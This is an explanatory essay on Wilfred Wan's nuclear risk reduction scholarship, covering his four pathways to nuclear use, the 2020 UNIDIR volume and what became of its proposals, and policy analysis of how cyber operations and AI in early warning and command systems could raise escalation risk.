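# Wilfred Wan on AI, Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Risk Reduction

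## Wan's early work and the four pathways to nuclear use, to 2019

Wilfred Wan is a political scientist who studies what could lead to nuclear use and how governments can make it less likely. His field, nuclear risk reduction, covers measures that lower this risk whether or not states give up any warheads. In 2019, as a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva, he grouped the possible routes to nuclear use into four types. His later work, much of it co-authored, extends to artificial intelligence, cyber operations and space systems.

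Wan took his doctorate in political science at the University of California, Irvine. He was a Stanton Nuclear Security Fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, and in Tokyo he worked at Hitotsubashi University and held a postdoctoral fellowship at the United Nations University, according to his biographies from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Dr Wilfred Wan*, and the European Leadership Network, *Wilfred Wan*. In his book *Regional Pathways to Nuclear Nonproliferation* (University of Georgia Press, 2018), he argued that regional arrangements could do more to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, using case studies from Northeast Asia, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. He left the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) for SIPRI in 2022 and has directed its Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme since then.

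### Basic concepts

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes five of them as nuclear weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Diplomats call them the P5. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have no such status. The treaty commits its parties to non-proliferation and disarmament, and they meet at periodic review conferences. In an *Explanation of vote* (2025) that France delivered for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States, the three governments still called the NPT the foundation for reaching a world without nuclear weapons.

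Nuclear-armed states rely on deterrence, the threat that an attacker will suffer more than it gains. This threat depends on a state's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Second-strike capability depends in turn on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to the forces. If NC3 breaks down, surviving missiles may never receive an order. If it produces a false warning, leaders may respond to an attack that never happened. This danger is greatest under launch on warning, in which a state fires after detecting an attack but before the warheads land.

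Strategic stability is the condition in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its force. Governments constantly appeal to it, often loosely. Lyons (2026), in *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency*, complains that words such as "stable" mean little until someone says against which adversaries. This matters for risk reduction because states that oppose a measure tend to do so in the name of stability.

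### From a list of proposals to a framework

Wan began by gathering proposals for nuclear risk reduction from academics, research institutes and governments. *Nuclear Risk Reduction: The State of Ideas* (Wan, 2019), written for a side event at an NPT preparatory meeting that year, defined risk reduction as decreasing the possibility of nuclear use, "whether deliberately or inadvertently", and grouped the proposals under doctrine, strategy, operations and transparency. Wan was not satisfied with this grouping. A switch that delays a missile launch, for instance, counts as an operational measure, but no government would install one without considering its strategy and doctrine. A label such as "no first use" can also cover quite different policies. Wan concluded that it would be more useful to start from the ways nuclear use might come about, a principle he credited to the political scientist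 Joseph Nye, who had applied it to US–Soviet relations in 1984.

Wan's fuller study, *Nuclear Risk Reduction: A Framework for Analysis*, followed on 27 June 2019. In UNIDIR's press release, *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2019), John Borrie, who led the institute's work on weapons of mass destruction, said that governments widely supported reducing nuclear risks and that the challenge was to turn that desire into action. Wan set out to provide a method for doing so.

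Analysts usually divide nuclear use into intentional and inadvertent, and count accidents, mistakes and unauthorized launches as inadvertent. Wan thinks this division fails for an important class of cases, such as a launch that a leader orders because of a false alarm. The leader acts on purpose but also makes a mistake, so the launch belongs in both categories. Adding a third category for everything else, an approach he found in a 2015 report by the campaign group Global Zero, doesn't solve the problem. A Dutch scheme from 2018 included intended use based on incorrect assumptions but, in Wan's reading, left out straightforward deliberate use. He instead proposes four pathways: doctrinal, escalatory, unauthorized and accidental.

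### The four pathways

**Doctrinal use** is use in line with a state's declared policy, including the parts it has left vague. China and India have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, though in 2003 India kept the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack. Russia's 2014 doctrine allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatens the existence of the state. Wan worries about how broadly such conditions can be interpreted. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government described nuclear weapons as a deterrent to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", and some readers took this to include cyberattacks. In 2010 it had described the role of nuclear weapons against non-nuclear attack as much diminished. An individual leader has to judge whether events meet the condition, and may be wrong about what the other side is doing.

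During the Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, President Kennedy announced on 22 October 1962 that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere with a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. His announcement widened the circumstances in which American policy called for nuclear use.

Wan's proposed measures for reducing doctrinal risk would stigmatize nuclear use, narrow the conditions for it or make doctrine clearer. States could reaffirm the 1985 statement by Reagan and Gorbachev that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They could adopt no-first-use policies, declare that the sole purpose of their nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack, or rule out a nuclear response to cyberattacks. They could also explain their doctrines to one another. Many military planners would resist, because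 they think an adversary who is unsure what would trigger a nuclear response will act more cautiously. Wan replies that this kind of deterrence depends on both sides showing restraint, which becomes less reliable as the number of nuclear-armed players grows and their understandings of deterrence diverge.

**Escalatory use** is the introduction of nuclear weapons into a conflict or crisis already under way. A state with weaker conventional forces may plan for it. Wan cites Khalid Kidwai, a former head of Pakistan's nuclear planning staff, who described the country's nuclear forces as a backup to its conventional ones. Escalation can also come from confusion, because some missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads and some satellites serve both nuclear and conventional operations. An attack on these satellites meant to hinder conventional forces may look like the start of a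 nuclear war.

Wan's main case is again from 1962. The US Navy was dropping depth charges and hand grenades to signal Soviet submarines to surface, and the crews did not always recognize the explosions as signals. One captain ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo. By some accounts he could not reach the General Staff, and he decided against firing only after consulting his officers, including the brigade's chief of staff. The Americans did not know the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. Historians disagree on whether the captain needed an order from Moscow to fire. Wan notes that if he did, a launch would have been unauthorized.

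The remedies here aim to raise the threshold for nuclear use when tempers are high:

- To make behaviour more predictable, states could exchange information on their forces and hold regular military-to-military talks.
- To strengthen restraint, they could keep nuclear systems apart from conventional ones, agree to leave NC3 out of cyber operations, lower the readiness of their forces and set up hotlines like the one Moscow and Washington created after the Cuban crisis.
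- To prevent crises in the first place, they could announce missile tests in advance and cut back on provocative flights and exercises.

**Unauthorized use** is use without the state's approval, whether by a rogue officer or by a group that has stolen or built a device. Wan traces the risk to unreliable personnel, launch authority delegated in advance, the black market in nuclear technology and poorly guarded material. The so-called Islamic State acquired about 40 kilograms of low-enriched uranium from Iraqi scientific institutions, but this falls far short of what a nuclear bomb requires. Wan acknowledges that experts consider a radiological "dirty bomb" more plausible.

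The coup of August 1991 is the case in which a government came closest to losing control of its arsenal from within. Eight members of the Soviet government declared a state of emergency and cut Mikhail Gorbachev off from the outside world for about 72 hours, including members of his own nuclear watch detail. Loyal officers allegedly disabled his nuclear briefcase. Two more briefcases, held by the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, reportedly stopped working once his had disappeared. As far as outsiders know, the safeguards on the long-range weapons therefore worked, but a retired colonel of the Strategic Rocket Forces later claimed that Soviet battlefield weapons had fewer safeguards.

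Wan proposes denying access through better physical and digital security, a global system for tracking weapons-usable material, intelligence sharing and independent domestic oversight of weapons programmes. Oversight is the hardest of these because about 83 per cent of the world's highly enriched uranium and plutonium was in non-civilian custody when he wrote, and outsiders know little about how states guard it.

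**Accidental use** results from technical or human error. Wan borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's explanation that small faults combine in ways nobody planned for when a system's parts interact in complex ways and depend closely on one another. In 1979 a simulated Soviet missile attack entered the live warning system at the North American Air Defense Command, and the report reached the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, before officers recognized the mistake.

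Some of the protections are built into the weapon, such as explosives that do not go off in a fire and permissive action links, which prevent arming or launch without a code. Others are rules for operators. The two-person rule requires two authorized people at every critical step. "Dual phenomenology", an American practice, requires two different kinds of sensor, such as an infrared satellite and a ground radar, to confirm an attack. States could also share data on launches and accidents, but Washington and Moscow, which agreed in 1998 to build a joint data centre and settled the details in 2000, had not built it by 2019. Wan mentions machine learning only briefly, saying it might reduce analysts' workload, and warns that added technology brings new sources of error.

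### The false alarm of 1983

The framework is meant for cases like the best-known close call, in 1983. The Soviet early-warning system reported, with "high reliability", that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and within seconds it reported four more. Lieutenant-Colonel Stanislav Petrov had no time to check the system, so he relied on instinct and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off a satellite's sensors.

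If he had passed the warning up as genuine and the leadership had launched, the people with the authority to order the launch would have done so deliberately. The usual division between intentional and accidental use would classify this as intentional and ignore the role of the clouds. Wan places use "driven by false alarm" under accidental use, which keeps the cause in view and directs attention to measures that might have helped, such as a second type of sensor or more time to decide. A no-first-use pledge would not have helped, because the leaders would have sincerely believed they were responding to an attack.

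The four categories overlap, though. "Doctrinal" refers to a state's policy, "escalatory" to the circumstances, "unauthorized" to who gave the order and "accidental" to what went wrong, so a single launch can fit several of them. A Soviet launch in 1983 would have looked doctrinal from inside the Kremlin. Wan concedes that his categories are not "hard and fast". He also suggests that accidental use can be thought of as inherently unauthorized, which is true of a warhead that detonates in a crash but not of a launch that the lawful leadership orders on bad information, as could have happened in 1983.

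Wan quotes the French analyst Bruno Tertrais, who calls it a "myth" that the risk of nuclear use is inherently and permanently high, and points out that nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945. Petrov's alarm can be evidence for or against Tertrais's view, since the system failed and a person caught the failure. Wan allows that responsible management rather than luck may explain the record, but argues that the management will still have to change as the technology around nuclear weapons does. That seems a fair reply, but in making it Wan gives up any claim to know how large the risk is.

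### How the pathways feed one another

Wan devotes a section to what he calls interactive effects. A vague doctrine can encourage escalation. Many Western analysts concluded from Russian references to limited nuclear strikes that Moscow had a plan to "escalate to de-escalate". Moscow denied it, but the belief alone could make a large Russian exercise look more threatening. Secrecy affects two pathways at once, because outsiders find it harder to rule out theft or an accident when a state hides how it guards and maintains its weapons.

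Crises matter most because they shorten the time for decisions and can raise the risk along all four pathways at once, as happened during the thirteen days of October 1962. Kennedy's pledge widened the scope for doctrinal use. High alert tied warning and response systems more tightly together, and the political scientist Scott Sagan later found many possible failures that nobody had anticipated or fixed. The depth charges brought one submarine crew close to escalation. The crew was out of touch with Moscow, and it was unclear who had the authority to fire. A measure that prevents or slows a crisis may therefore do more good than its place in any one column of Wan's tables suggests.

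### The dispute over alert levels

Interactions can also work against a measure. Wan observes that nearly everyone supports reducing nuclear risk, but a step that looks like risk reduction to one state can look like added risk to another. He presents this as the main difficulty of the field. His leading example is "de-alerting", or lowering the operational readiness of nuclear forces, which could mean storing warheads apart from missiles, removing guidance systems, blocking silo lids or fitting switches that delay a launch.

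Supporters of de-alerting argue that weapons ready to fire within minutes leave no time to discover a mistake. In 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution recognizing that high readiness raises the risk of unintentional or accidental use, according to UN News' *General Assembly seeks to minimize threat posed by nuclear weapons* (2007). In another resolution, "Reducing nuclear danger", it called on the P5 to take steps towards de-alerting. Hans Kristensen and Matthew McKinzie, in UNIDIR's *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), called the case for high alert circular, since forces are on alert because other forces are, and argued that states could stand down safely.

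Opponents of de-alerting fear that countries would rush to put their weapons back on alert in a crisis. The Obama administration studied lower alert rates for land-based missiles and fewer missile submarines at sea. Its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in a Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) article on the debate, concluded that such steps could give an adversary "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete". Wan adds two objections, that de-alerting makes force postures less predictable and that it weakens the credibility of deterrence. Britain gave different reasons when a UN committee voted 124 to 3 to take all nuclear weapons off high alert, with the three Western nuclear powers against. Its ambassador said that much de-alerting had already happened and that the number of weapons mattered more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN c'tee: Remove nuclear weapons from high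 alert*.

The positions have hardly changed. In 2024 the General Assembly passed a resolution, again titled "Reducing nuclear danger", by 124 votes to 50 with 11 abstentions (Reaching Critical Will, *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024*, 2024). Nuclear forces also remain on alert. Kristensen and McKinzie counted nearly 2,000 warheads ready for use at short notice. SIPRI estimated that between 2,100 and 2,200 were at the highest readiness in January 2026, most of them Russian or American (osna.fm, *Nuclear Arms Build-Up Raises Global Risks, Says Peace Institute SIPRI*).

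Sorting by pathway helps to explain part of the disagreement over de-alerting. The General Assembly was worried chiefly about accidental use, and the Obama administration about escalation in a crisis, so each could be right about its own pathway. But the two sides also disagree about what de-alerting would do in a crisis. Supporters expect the extra time to calm leaders down, while opponents expect a race to re-alert. Classifying the risks cannot settle that, because the answer depends on details such as how long re-alerting takes, whether the other side can see it happening, and how much of the force could survive a first strike in the meantime. Even if the two sides agreed on those details, they would still have to weigh a smaller chance of accident against a larger chance of pre-emption, and Wan offers no probabilities or common scale for doing so. He writes that he does not analyse the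 pros and cons of individual measures, and he sets aside the question of whether de-alerting weakens deterrence.

The framework is more useful for finding measures that reduce the risk on one pathway without obviously raising it on another. Many of these measures address unauthorized and accidental use, where a state can act alone and gives up little by doing so. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Group Statement: Supporting Nuclear Fail-safe* (February 2026) makes this case for internal "fail-safe" reviews of a country's nuclear systems, which need no negotiation, treaty or verification. Doctrinal and escalatory measures are harder to agree on because they concern what states want their weapons for.

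Wan proposed working through the arguments region by region rather than in the abstract. He suggested that a limit on exercises in the Baltics makes sense only after someone has asked how both NATO and Russia see it, and that the Korean Peninsula would need its own list of likely triggers and its own measures. He pursued the idea in a volume he edited in 2020, which reprints the framework.

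## Closing Pathways to Use in 2020 and what became of its proposals

UNIDIR published *Nuclear Risk Reduction: Closing Pathways to Use* on 20 April 2020 and announced it in a press release headed *"Drastic Action" Required to Address Increased Risk of Nuclear Weapons Use* (2020). Wan edited the volume, wrote its opening and closing chapters, and brought in six specialists to apply the four pathways to particular settings. Two wrote about great-power competition and technology, which affect every nuclear-armed state, and the other four each covered a region.

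The regional chapters proposed measures suited to each region, as Wan had hoped. But they also repeatedly traced a region's dangers to sources outside it, and Wan concluded that a purely regional approach would not be enough.

### What the contributors found

Ankit Panda, then at the Federation of American Scientists, wrote about the United States, Russia and China. His main finding is that each plans around the worst reading of the others' doctrines, and that none believes greater openness would make it safer. For example, the United States believed Russia planned to "escalate to de-escalate". Moscow and Beijing saw American missile defences as a threat, though Washington said they were meant for states like North Korea. Panda also describes how a danger could arise without hostile intent, if Russia's early-warning system mistook American interceptors fired at North Korean missiles for an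 American attack.

Manpreet Sethi, of the Centre for Air Power Studies in New Delhi, describes Southern Asia as a nuclear chain in which China builds its forces with the United States in mind, India worries about China, and Pakistan worries about India. A change at one end therefore affects the other, and India will not discuss nuclear risk seriously without China. Sethi recommends a "mop where you can" approach, in which any two of the four states take any opportunity they find. For example, China and India could turn their separate no-first-use pledges into a treaty.

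Israel is the only state in the Middle East with nuclear weapons, though it neither confirms nor denies having them. Hassan Elbahtimy of King's College London thinks the classic scenario for Israeli nuclear use, an overwhelming Arab invasion, is no longer credible. He worries more about the growing presence of outside nuclear powers, whose forces could clash, as American and Russian forces might have in Syria. Because addressing Israel's arsenal directly has gone badly before, he prefers a "backdoor" approach through general confidence-building.

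Tanya Ogilvie-White, of the Australian National University, found all four pathways widening on the Korean Peninsula. In purely doctrinal terms, she sees the United States as the biggest risk there. Some analysts read its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review as allowing nuclear use early in a conventional war, while North Korea's smaller capabilities limit what it can plan for. Ogilvie-White takes some hope from North Korea's closure of its Punggye-ri test site in May 2018, after Chinese geologists warned that it might collapse. If outside warnings influenced that decision, they might influence later ones. But the closure came shortly before Kim Jong Un's first summit with Donald Trump, so safety may not have been the main motive.

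Ulrich Kühn, of the University of Hamburg, agrees with officials that nuclear risk in the Euro-Atlantic region has grown, but thinks they wrongly concentrate on catastrophic but improbable scenarios and misread each other's plans. In a crisis, two governments acting on false assumptions could cause the war they were trying to prevent. Kühn proposes holding regular seminars on doctrine and setting up risk reduction centres for the Baltic and Black Sea regions, where military liaison officers could exchange information.

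### Borrie on technology

John Borrie's chapter helps to explain why unlikely scenarios have so much influence. Nuclear planners have to prepare for them because missing one could cost a state its second-strike capability. A Russian or Chinese planner has to consider an American first strike, followed by missile defences that stop whatever survives. An American planner has to consider a Russian attack on the satellites and ground stations of US NC3. Borrie does not argue that either is likely. His point is that new technologies make them harder to rule out, in four ways:

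- Some technologies, such as missile defences, anti-satellite weapons and cyberattacks on missiles before launch, weaken a rival's missile and space forces.
- Precise long-range conventional weapons can do jobs that once required nuclear ones, such as destroying nuclear forces or NC3. Cyber intrusions can have a related effect by making operators doubt their own systems.
- Better satellites, drones and machine learning can help a state track nuclear forces that its rival depends on hiding.
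- More precise nuclear weapons with smaller yields make a nuclear threat more believable, and arguably make the weapons easier to use.

Hypersonic glide vehicles, which separate from a rocket and manoeuvre towards their targets at great speed, are one example of how this could go wrong. The defender may not know whether the warhead is nuclear or conventional, or what it is aimed at, and has little time to find out. If leaders fear that it is heading for their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), they may feel they must use their nuclear weapons before they lose the ability to do so. Defences against these vehicles are expensive, and Borrie expects some governments to widen the conditions for nuclear use or put their forces on higher alert instead, which would add to the risk in peacetime too.

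Wan was more tentative about AI because it was unclear how far nuclear-armed states were using it in their nuclear forces. He thought they would try to use it to interpret early-warning data, support decisions and search for an adversary's mobile launchers. He quoted a 2018 RAND study by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn to point out that an AI system with no connection to nuclear launchers could still advise people on escalation.

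Borrie worries most that an adversary might hack such a system or feed it false data. Machine-learning systems are often hard to inspect, so the people relying on one might not know whether it was sound. If they discovered tampering during a crisis, they could lose confidence in their nuclear forces and feel pressure to use them early. Undetected tampering could lead them to act on a false picture of the enemy's actions. Rivals might also be unsure how the other side reached its launch decisions.

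Borrie argues here from how the technology works and cites no case of an adversary subverting an AI system in a nuclear role. His argument applies even if the AI performs well, because people would trust a more accurate system more, and tampering with it could then do more harm. A reliable way to inspect these systems would weaken the argument, and Borrie limits his claim about inspection to the techniques of the time.

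Borrie proposes three steps, which governments could take in sequence or together. The first is to understand the effects of the technologies. He endorses a proposal by the arms control specialist Lewis Dunn for advisory boards of former senior officials from the United States, Russia and China. He also proposes military-to-military talks and an international conference open to all interested states, because the P5's discussions leave out four nuclear-armed countries.

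The second step is to **clarify or restrict behaviour**. States could declare whether their hypersonic weapons are nuclear or conventional and promise not to be the first to use them against another state's NC3. They could give notice before moving a satellite close to someone else's, avoid creating debris when testing anti-satellite weapons, and store shorter-range nuclear weapons away from their launchers. This kind of unilateral restraint has a precedent. In the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991, President George H. W. Bush withdrew shorter-range nuclear weapons from American surface ships and attack submarines and called on the Soviet Union to reciprocate, which it did.

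The third is to **restrict capabilities**. Borrie's priority was to extend New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces. He also wanted to limit nuclear-armed cruise missiles, starting by having states without them promise not to acquire any.

Borrie names AI only at the first step. He wants nuclear rivals to understand each other's use of it, so that it will "lengthen, rather than shorten, the fuze in a crisis". He proposes several specific limits on missiles and satellites but none on AI.

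Wan spends only a few lines of his opening chapter on AI. He expects AI and machine learning to play larger roles in early warning and in command and control. He lists them with space infrastructure and new missiles as developments that could make systems more complex and leave people less time to decide. In 2020, Wan saw AI as one of several reasons why nuclear risk is a "moving target". Borrie provides the volume's account of how AI could cause a disaster.

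### Four recommendations and a timetable

In the closing chapter, Wan groups the contributors' proposals into four recommendations. The first is more strategic dialogue, because he thought more ambitious measures were not feasible while trust was so low. Sethi favors dialogue because it involves "no commitment or constraining of capability". This makes it easy to accept, but it also means a government can talk for years without changing anything.

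Wan's second recommendation is to preserve existing restraint, put it into formal agreements where possible and add to it. Extending New START was the most urgent item. The third is to make better use of notifications, signals and crisis channels. Wan warns that too much information can confuse decision makers, and that channels can fail when relations worsen, as happened to the American–Russian hotline for avoiding clashes in Syria. The fourth is a political commitment to reduce nuclear risk, which could include reaffirming the Reagan–Gorbachev statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and holding a series of summits like those on nuclear security.

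He also set out a timetable:

- Immediately, states would affirm their commitment to risk reduction, at the 2020 NPT review conference or through a separate high-level statement.
- Within 12 to 18 months, they would take the subject to a dedicated forum that could include states outside the NPT. The United States and Russia would make extending New START a priority, the P5 would continue their exchange on doctrine and make it more transparent, and nuclear-armed states and their allies would review their hotlines and agreements on military incidents.
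- After 18 months, states would address the insecurities behind the risk. They could consider new agreements with mutual limits, possibly covering cyber and space, and review their own doctrines and forces.

By the time the volume came out, governments had postponed the review conference because of the pandemic. The plan also had a deeper weakness, in that its later steps were meant to build on shared understandings that Wan wrote the early steps would "hopefully" produce. He did not explain how states should proceed if the early steps succeeded without producing them.

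### NATO's part

In December 2020, Wan applied the framework to NATO in a paper for the Istituto Affari Internazionali, a research institute in Rome. He found useful precedents in the alliance's history. After the Cold War, NATO eliminated its ground-launched nuclear weapons, removed nuclear weapons from surface ships, ended its standing peacetime plans for nuclear use and lowered the readiness of its nuclear-capable aircraft. In 1996, when Russia objected to enlargement, NATO ministers declared that they had "no intention, no plan, and no reason" to put nuclear weapons in new member states.

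Wan saw crisis avoidance as the most likely area of common interest with Russia. He suggested regular exchanges through the NATO-Russia Council, where the two sides had briefed each other on maritime exercises as recently as 2019. He also thought NATO's partnership programme could support cooperation on nuclear safety and security, which would address unauthorized and accidental use.

He was less sure that a nuclear alliance could lead a long-term effort to reduce reliance on nuclear weapons. Low-yield weapons and larger exercises near Russia may make NATO's deterrent more credible, but Moscow may see them as preparations for an attack. Wan recognized that Russia's military brinkmanship caused the same kind of problem for NATO. He suggested that looking at risk outside the terms of deterrence might mean reconsidering whether to reduce or withdraw American tactical nuclear weapons in Europe.

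The paper also contains an early reference by Wan to human control. He repeated his 2019 warning that added technology brings new errors, and wrote that a commitment to keep people involved in decisions linked to early warning and NC3 could limit the damage from a technical fault.

### What governments did

The timetable's clearest success came within ten months, when Presidents Biden and Putin extended New START for five years in early 2021. This kept the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads on each side (RAND, *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe*, 2026). The volume probably had little to do with the extension. Panda had noted that Russia was already offering an unconditional extension and that the Trump administration had not responded. The US position changed when Biden became president.

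Borrie had argued that extending New START would buy time to discuss newer weapons, but according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026), there is little evidence that either the United States or Russia made much effort to prepare for the treaty's end. Wan had valued the treaty as one of the few areas where data still supported some trust, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and most of the data exchange stopped long before the limits lapsed.

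New START expired in February 2026, and its terms allowed no further extension. Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the central limits for another year. Acheson (2026) recounts in *No More New START* that the Trump administration never formally replied and insisted on talks that included China. Afterwards Washington proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. *Closing Pathways to Use* had warned in 2020 against making the treaty's survival depend on China, and that disagreement was still unresolved when the treaty expired. Karim Haggag, SIPRI's director, responded to the expiry by arguing that stronger deterrence would not be enough for Europe without a workable approach to arms control. He thought a European initiative could soften the effects but not replace an agreement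 among China, Russia and the United States.

The volume's proposal to revive the Open Skies Treaty failed sooner. The treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States left it in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021.

The leaders of the P5 made the political statement Wan wanted in January 2022, when they jointly reaffirmed the Reagan–Gorbachev statement. Panda had questioned whether Washington, Moscow and Beijing could realistically do so. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine seven weeks after the P5 statement. The invasion did not strictly violate the statement, which had not promised peace between nuclear and non-nuclear states. But Wan had hoped such a declaration would have "significant reverberations", and the closer engagement he had in mind did not follow. No forum of the kind he proposed, devoted to risk reduction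 and including all nine nuclear-armed states, appears to have met.

The postponed review conference took place in August 2022 and ended without a consensus document because Russia alone blocked it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The next conference also failed. On 22 May 2026, its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, announced that consensus on an eight-page draft was impossible, Flatoff and Kimball reported from New York in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

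Many delegates blamed the review conference's failure on a dispute over a paragraph about Iran. In *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, Wan (2026) argued that this explanation concealed the shortcomings of the draft itself. He pointed out that Viet, unlike the presidents in 2015 and 2022, had not submitted the final draft because he knew he lacked the votes. Sethi and Samudra (2026), one of them a former contributor to Wan's work, took a similar view in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, writing that people had been quick to blame the failure on a single paragraph.

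Some of the 2020 advice still applies because governments have not acted on it. In June 2026 Chatham House recommended that the P5 strengthen their stalled dialogue on doctrine, new technologies and crisis communication, much as Wan and Borrie had. Later that year Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that superpower-era arms control could work among three major nuclear powers, and reported that nuclear-armed states were investing in deterrence rather than cooperation.

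### Risk reduction and disarmament

One objection to Wan's approach is that it may make nuclear arsenals more acceptable. In the 2020 volume, Ogilvie-White wanted extensive engagement with North Korea but acknowledged that it could unintentionally legitimize Pyongyang's weapons. By Sethi's account, China applies the same reasoning to India, which it considers an illegitimate nuclear state, and refuses strategic negotiations that might suggest otherwise. Wan accepts that engaging states outside the NPT may undermine non-proliferation norms and so increase risk in another way. He still favours it because these states have weapons that could be used whether or not anyone recognizes them.

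Another objection is that governments may offer risk reduction in place of disarmament. A nuclear-armed state can accept a hotline or a joint statement much more easily than it can give up warheads. The drafting of the 2026 text supports this worry somewhat. The fourth revision still mentioned strategic risk reduction and the principle that a nuclear war cannot be won, but lost several stronger passages on disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* blames the P5 for the removal of any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations, which left a vague call for "constructive dialogue".

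Wan had answered this objection in his NATO paper, writing that risk reduction "is not a substitute for nuclear disarmament" because some risk of use will remain as long as the weapons exist. He argued that practical cooperation could build the trust that disarmament needs. This describes what risk reduction should do, but governments can still use it as an excuse not to disarm. Nor has cooperation since 2020 led to disarmament as hoped. New START was extended but no successor followed, and the P5 statement did not lead to disarmament talks.

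The nuclear powers resisted disarmament, though, without offering much risk reduction in return. The Arms Control Association noted that the P5 also disagreed about how, and even whether, to reduce nuclear risks. Viet told the association's annual meeting that the growing appeal of nuclear weapons had seriously affected risk reduction itself, according to its *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*.

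The objection also applies more to a crisis hotline than to limits like those in New START or a withdrawal of tactical weapons from Europe. A hotline leaves every warhead in place, so its value for disarmament depends entirely on what governments do next, while the other measures would constrain arsenals directly. Wan's case is strongest for these direct constraints, which have also proved the hardest to keep or obtain.

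## How AI, cyber and space capabilities could cause nuclear escalation, 2021 to 2026

Wan left most of the discussion of technology in the 2020 volume to Borrie, but took up the subject himself a year later, beginning with cyber operations. His November 2021 commentary for the European Leadership Network, *The nuclear consequences of cyber vulnerabilities*, describes two recent intrusions. In December 2020 investigators discovered "long duration activity" against the National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages the American stockpile. In April 2021 hackers targeted a firm linked to the design of Russian nuclear submarines. Neither operation appears to have affected a weapon.

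Like Borrie, Wan worried that a government might lose confidence in its weapons after finding an intruder, and feel pressure to use them early. He did not expect a hacker to set off a warhead. An intruder might get into the weapons themselves. In 2018 Pentagon testers using fairly simple tools routinely found serious flaws in weapons under development. An intruder might also use a supplier to reach nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, even those not connected to the internet, and deliberately cause the kind of false warning that has so far happened by accident. A cyber operation might also blind radars and air defences so that conventional weapons could reach nuclear forces.

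The commentary accompanied *The Cyber–Nuclear Nexus* (2021), a longer UNIDIR study in which Wan, Kastelic and Krabill searched published doctrines for clues to which cyber operations might provoke a nuclear response. They concluded that the red lines begin with threats to a state's ability to retaliate. Beyond that, states are unclear, sometimes deliberately. Several leave room for a nuclear response to an attack on critical infrastructure, for example, but each decides for itself what counts as critical. Doctrines are weak evidence of how leaders would behave, and better evidence may never appear, because governments keep their cyber operations and nuclear systems secret. Wan doubted that a cyber equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis would ever become public.

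### AI in warning and command systems

Wan's programme at SIPRI tracks nuclear forces and doctrines and also covers biological and chemical weapons, missile proliferation and space security, according to SIPRI's *Weapons of mass destruction*. It produces its AI studies jointly with other parts of the institute. Fei Su, who works in SIPRI's China and Asia Security Programme, was lead author of the main study, which she wrote with Wan, his programme colleague Vladislav Chernavskikh, and Lora Saalman, a specialist on China.

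*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) describes three ways AI could weaken strategic stability. One is through errors in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where states might use AI to detect attacks, select targets and advise leaders.

A warning system can report an attack that isn't happening (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative). Making a system more sensitive generally means fewer missed attacks but more false alarms. A government that fears missing a stealthy strike will want faster and more sensitive automated warning, so it may have to accept more false alarms. Even a very low error rate can matter because real attacks are rare. A system that examined 50,000 harmless events a year and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would produce five false alarms a year.

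Su and colleagues add that there have been too few nuclear crises to train an AI system on, which they think forces developers to rely on large language models trained on general text. This claim seems too strong for early warning, since missile tests and space launches provide many examples of what a launch looks like. It is more convincing for systems that advise leaders, because there is little data on how governments behave on the brink of nuclear war.

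Su and colleagues share Borrie's worries about opaque systems and corrupted data. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar quoted in the report, expects people to doubt an AI system's conclusions in an emergency if they cannot see how it reached them. The opposite danger, that people trust the machine too readily, is central to the debate about human control.

Su and colleagues acknowledge that AI could also improve warning, since it might sort sensor data faster and detect an attack sooner, which could give leaders more time. The gain depends on geography, because little time can be saved when a missile arrives within minutes, and on how the armed forces use the extra time. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, warn that AI may push commanders to react faster, in which case leaders would gain no time. They also list technical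 weaknesses, including bias, invented outputs and brittleness, which means that a system fails in conditions unlike those it was trained on. These weaknesses are dangerous if a state adopts AI anyway, but they also give a cautious military good reason to wait.

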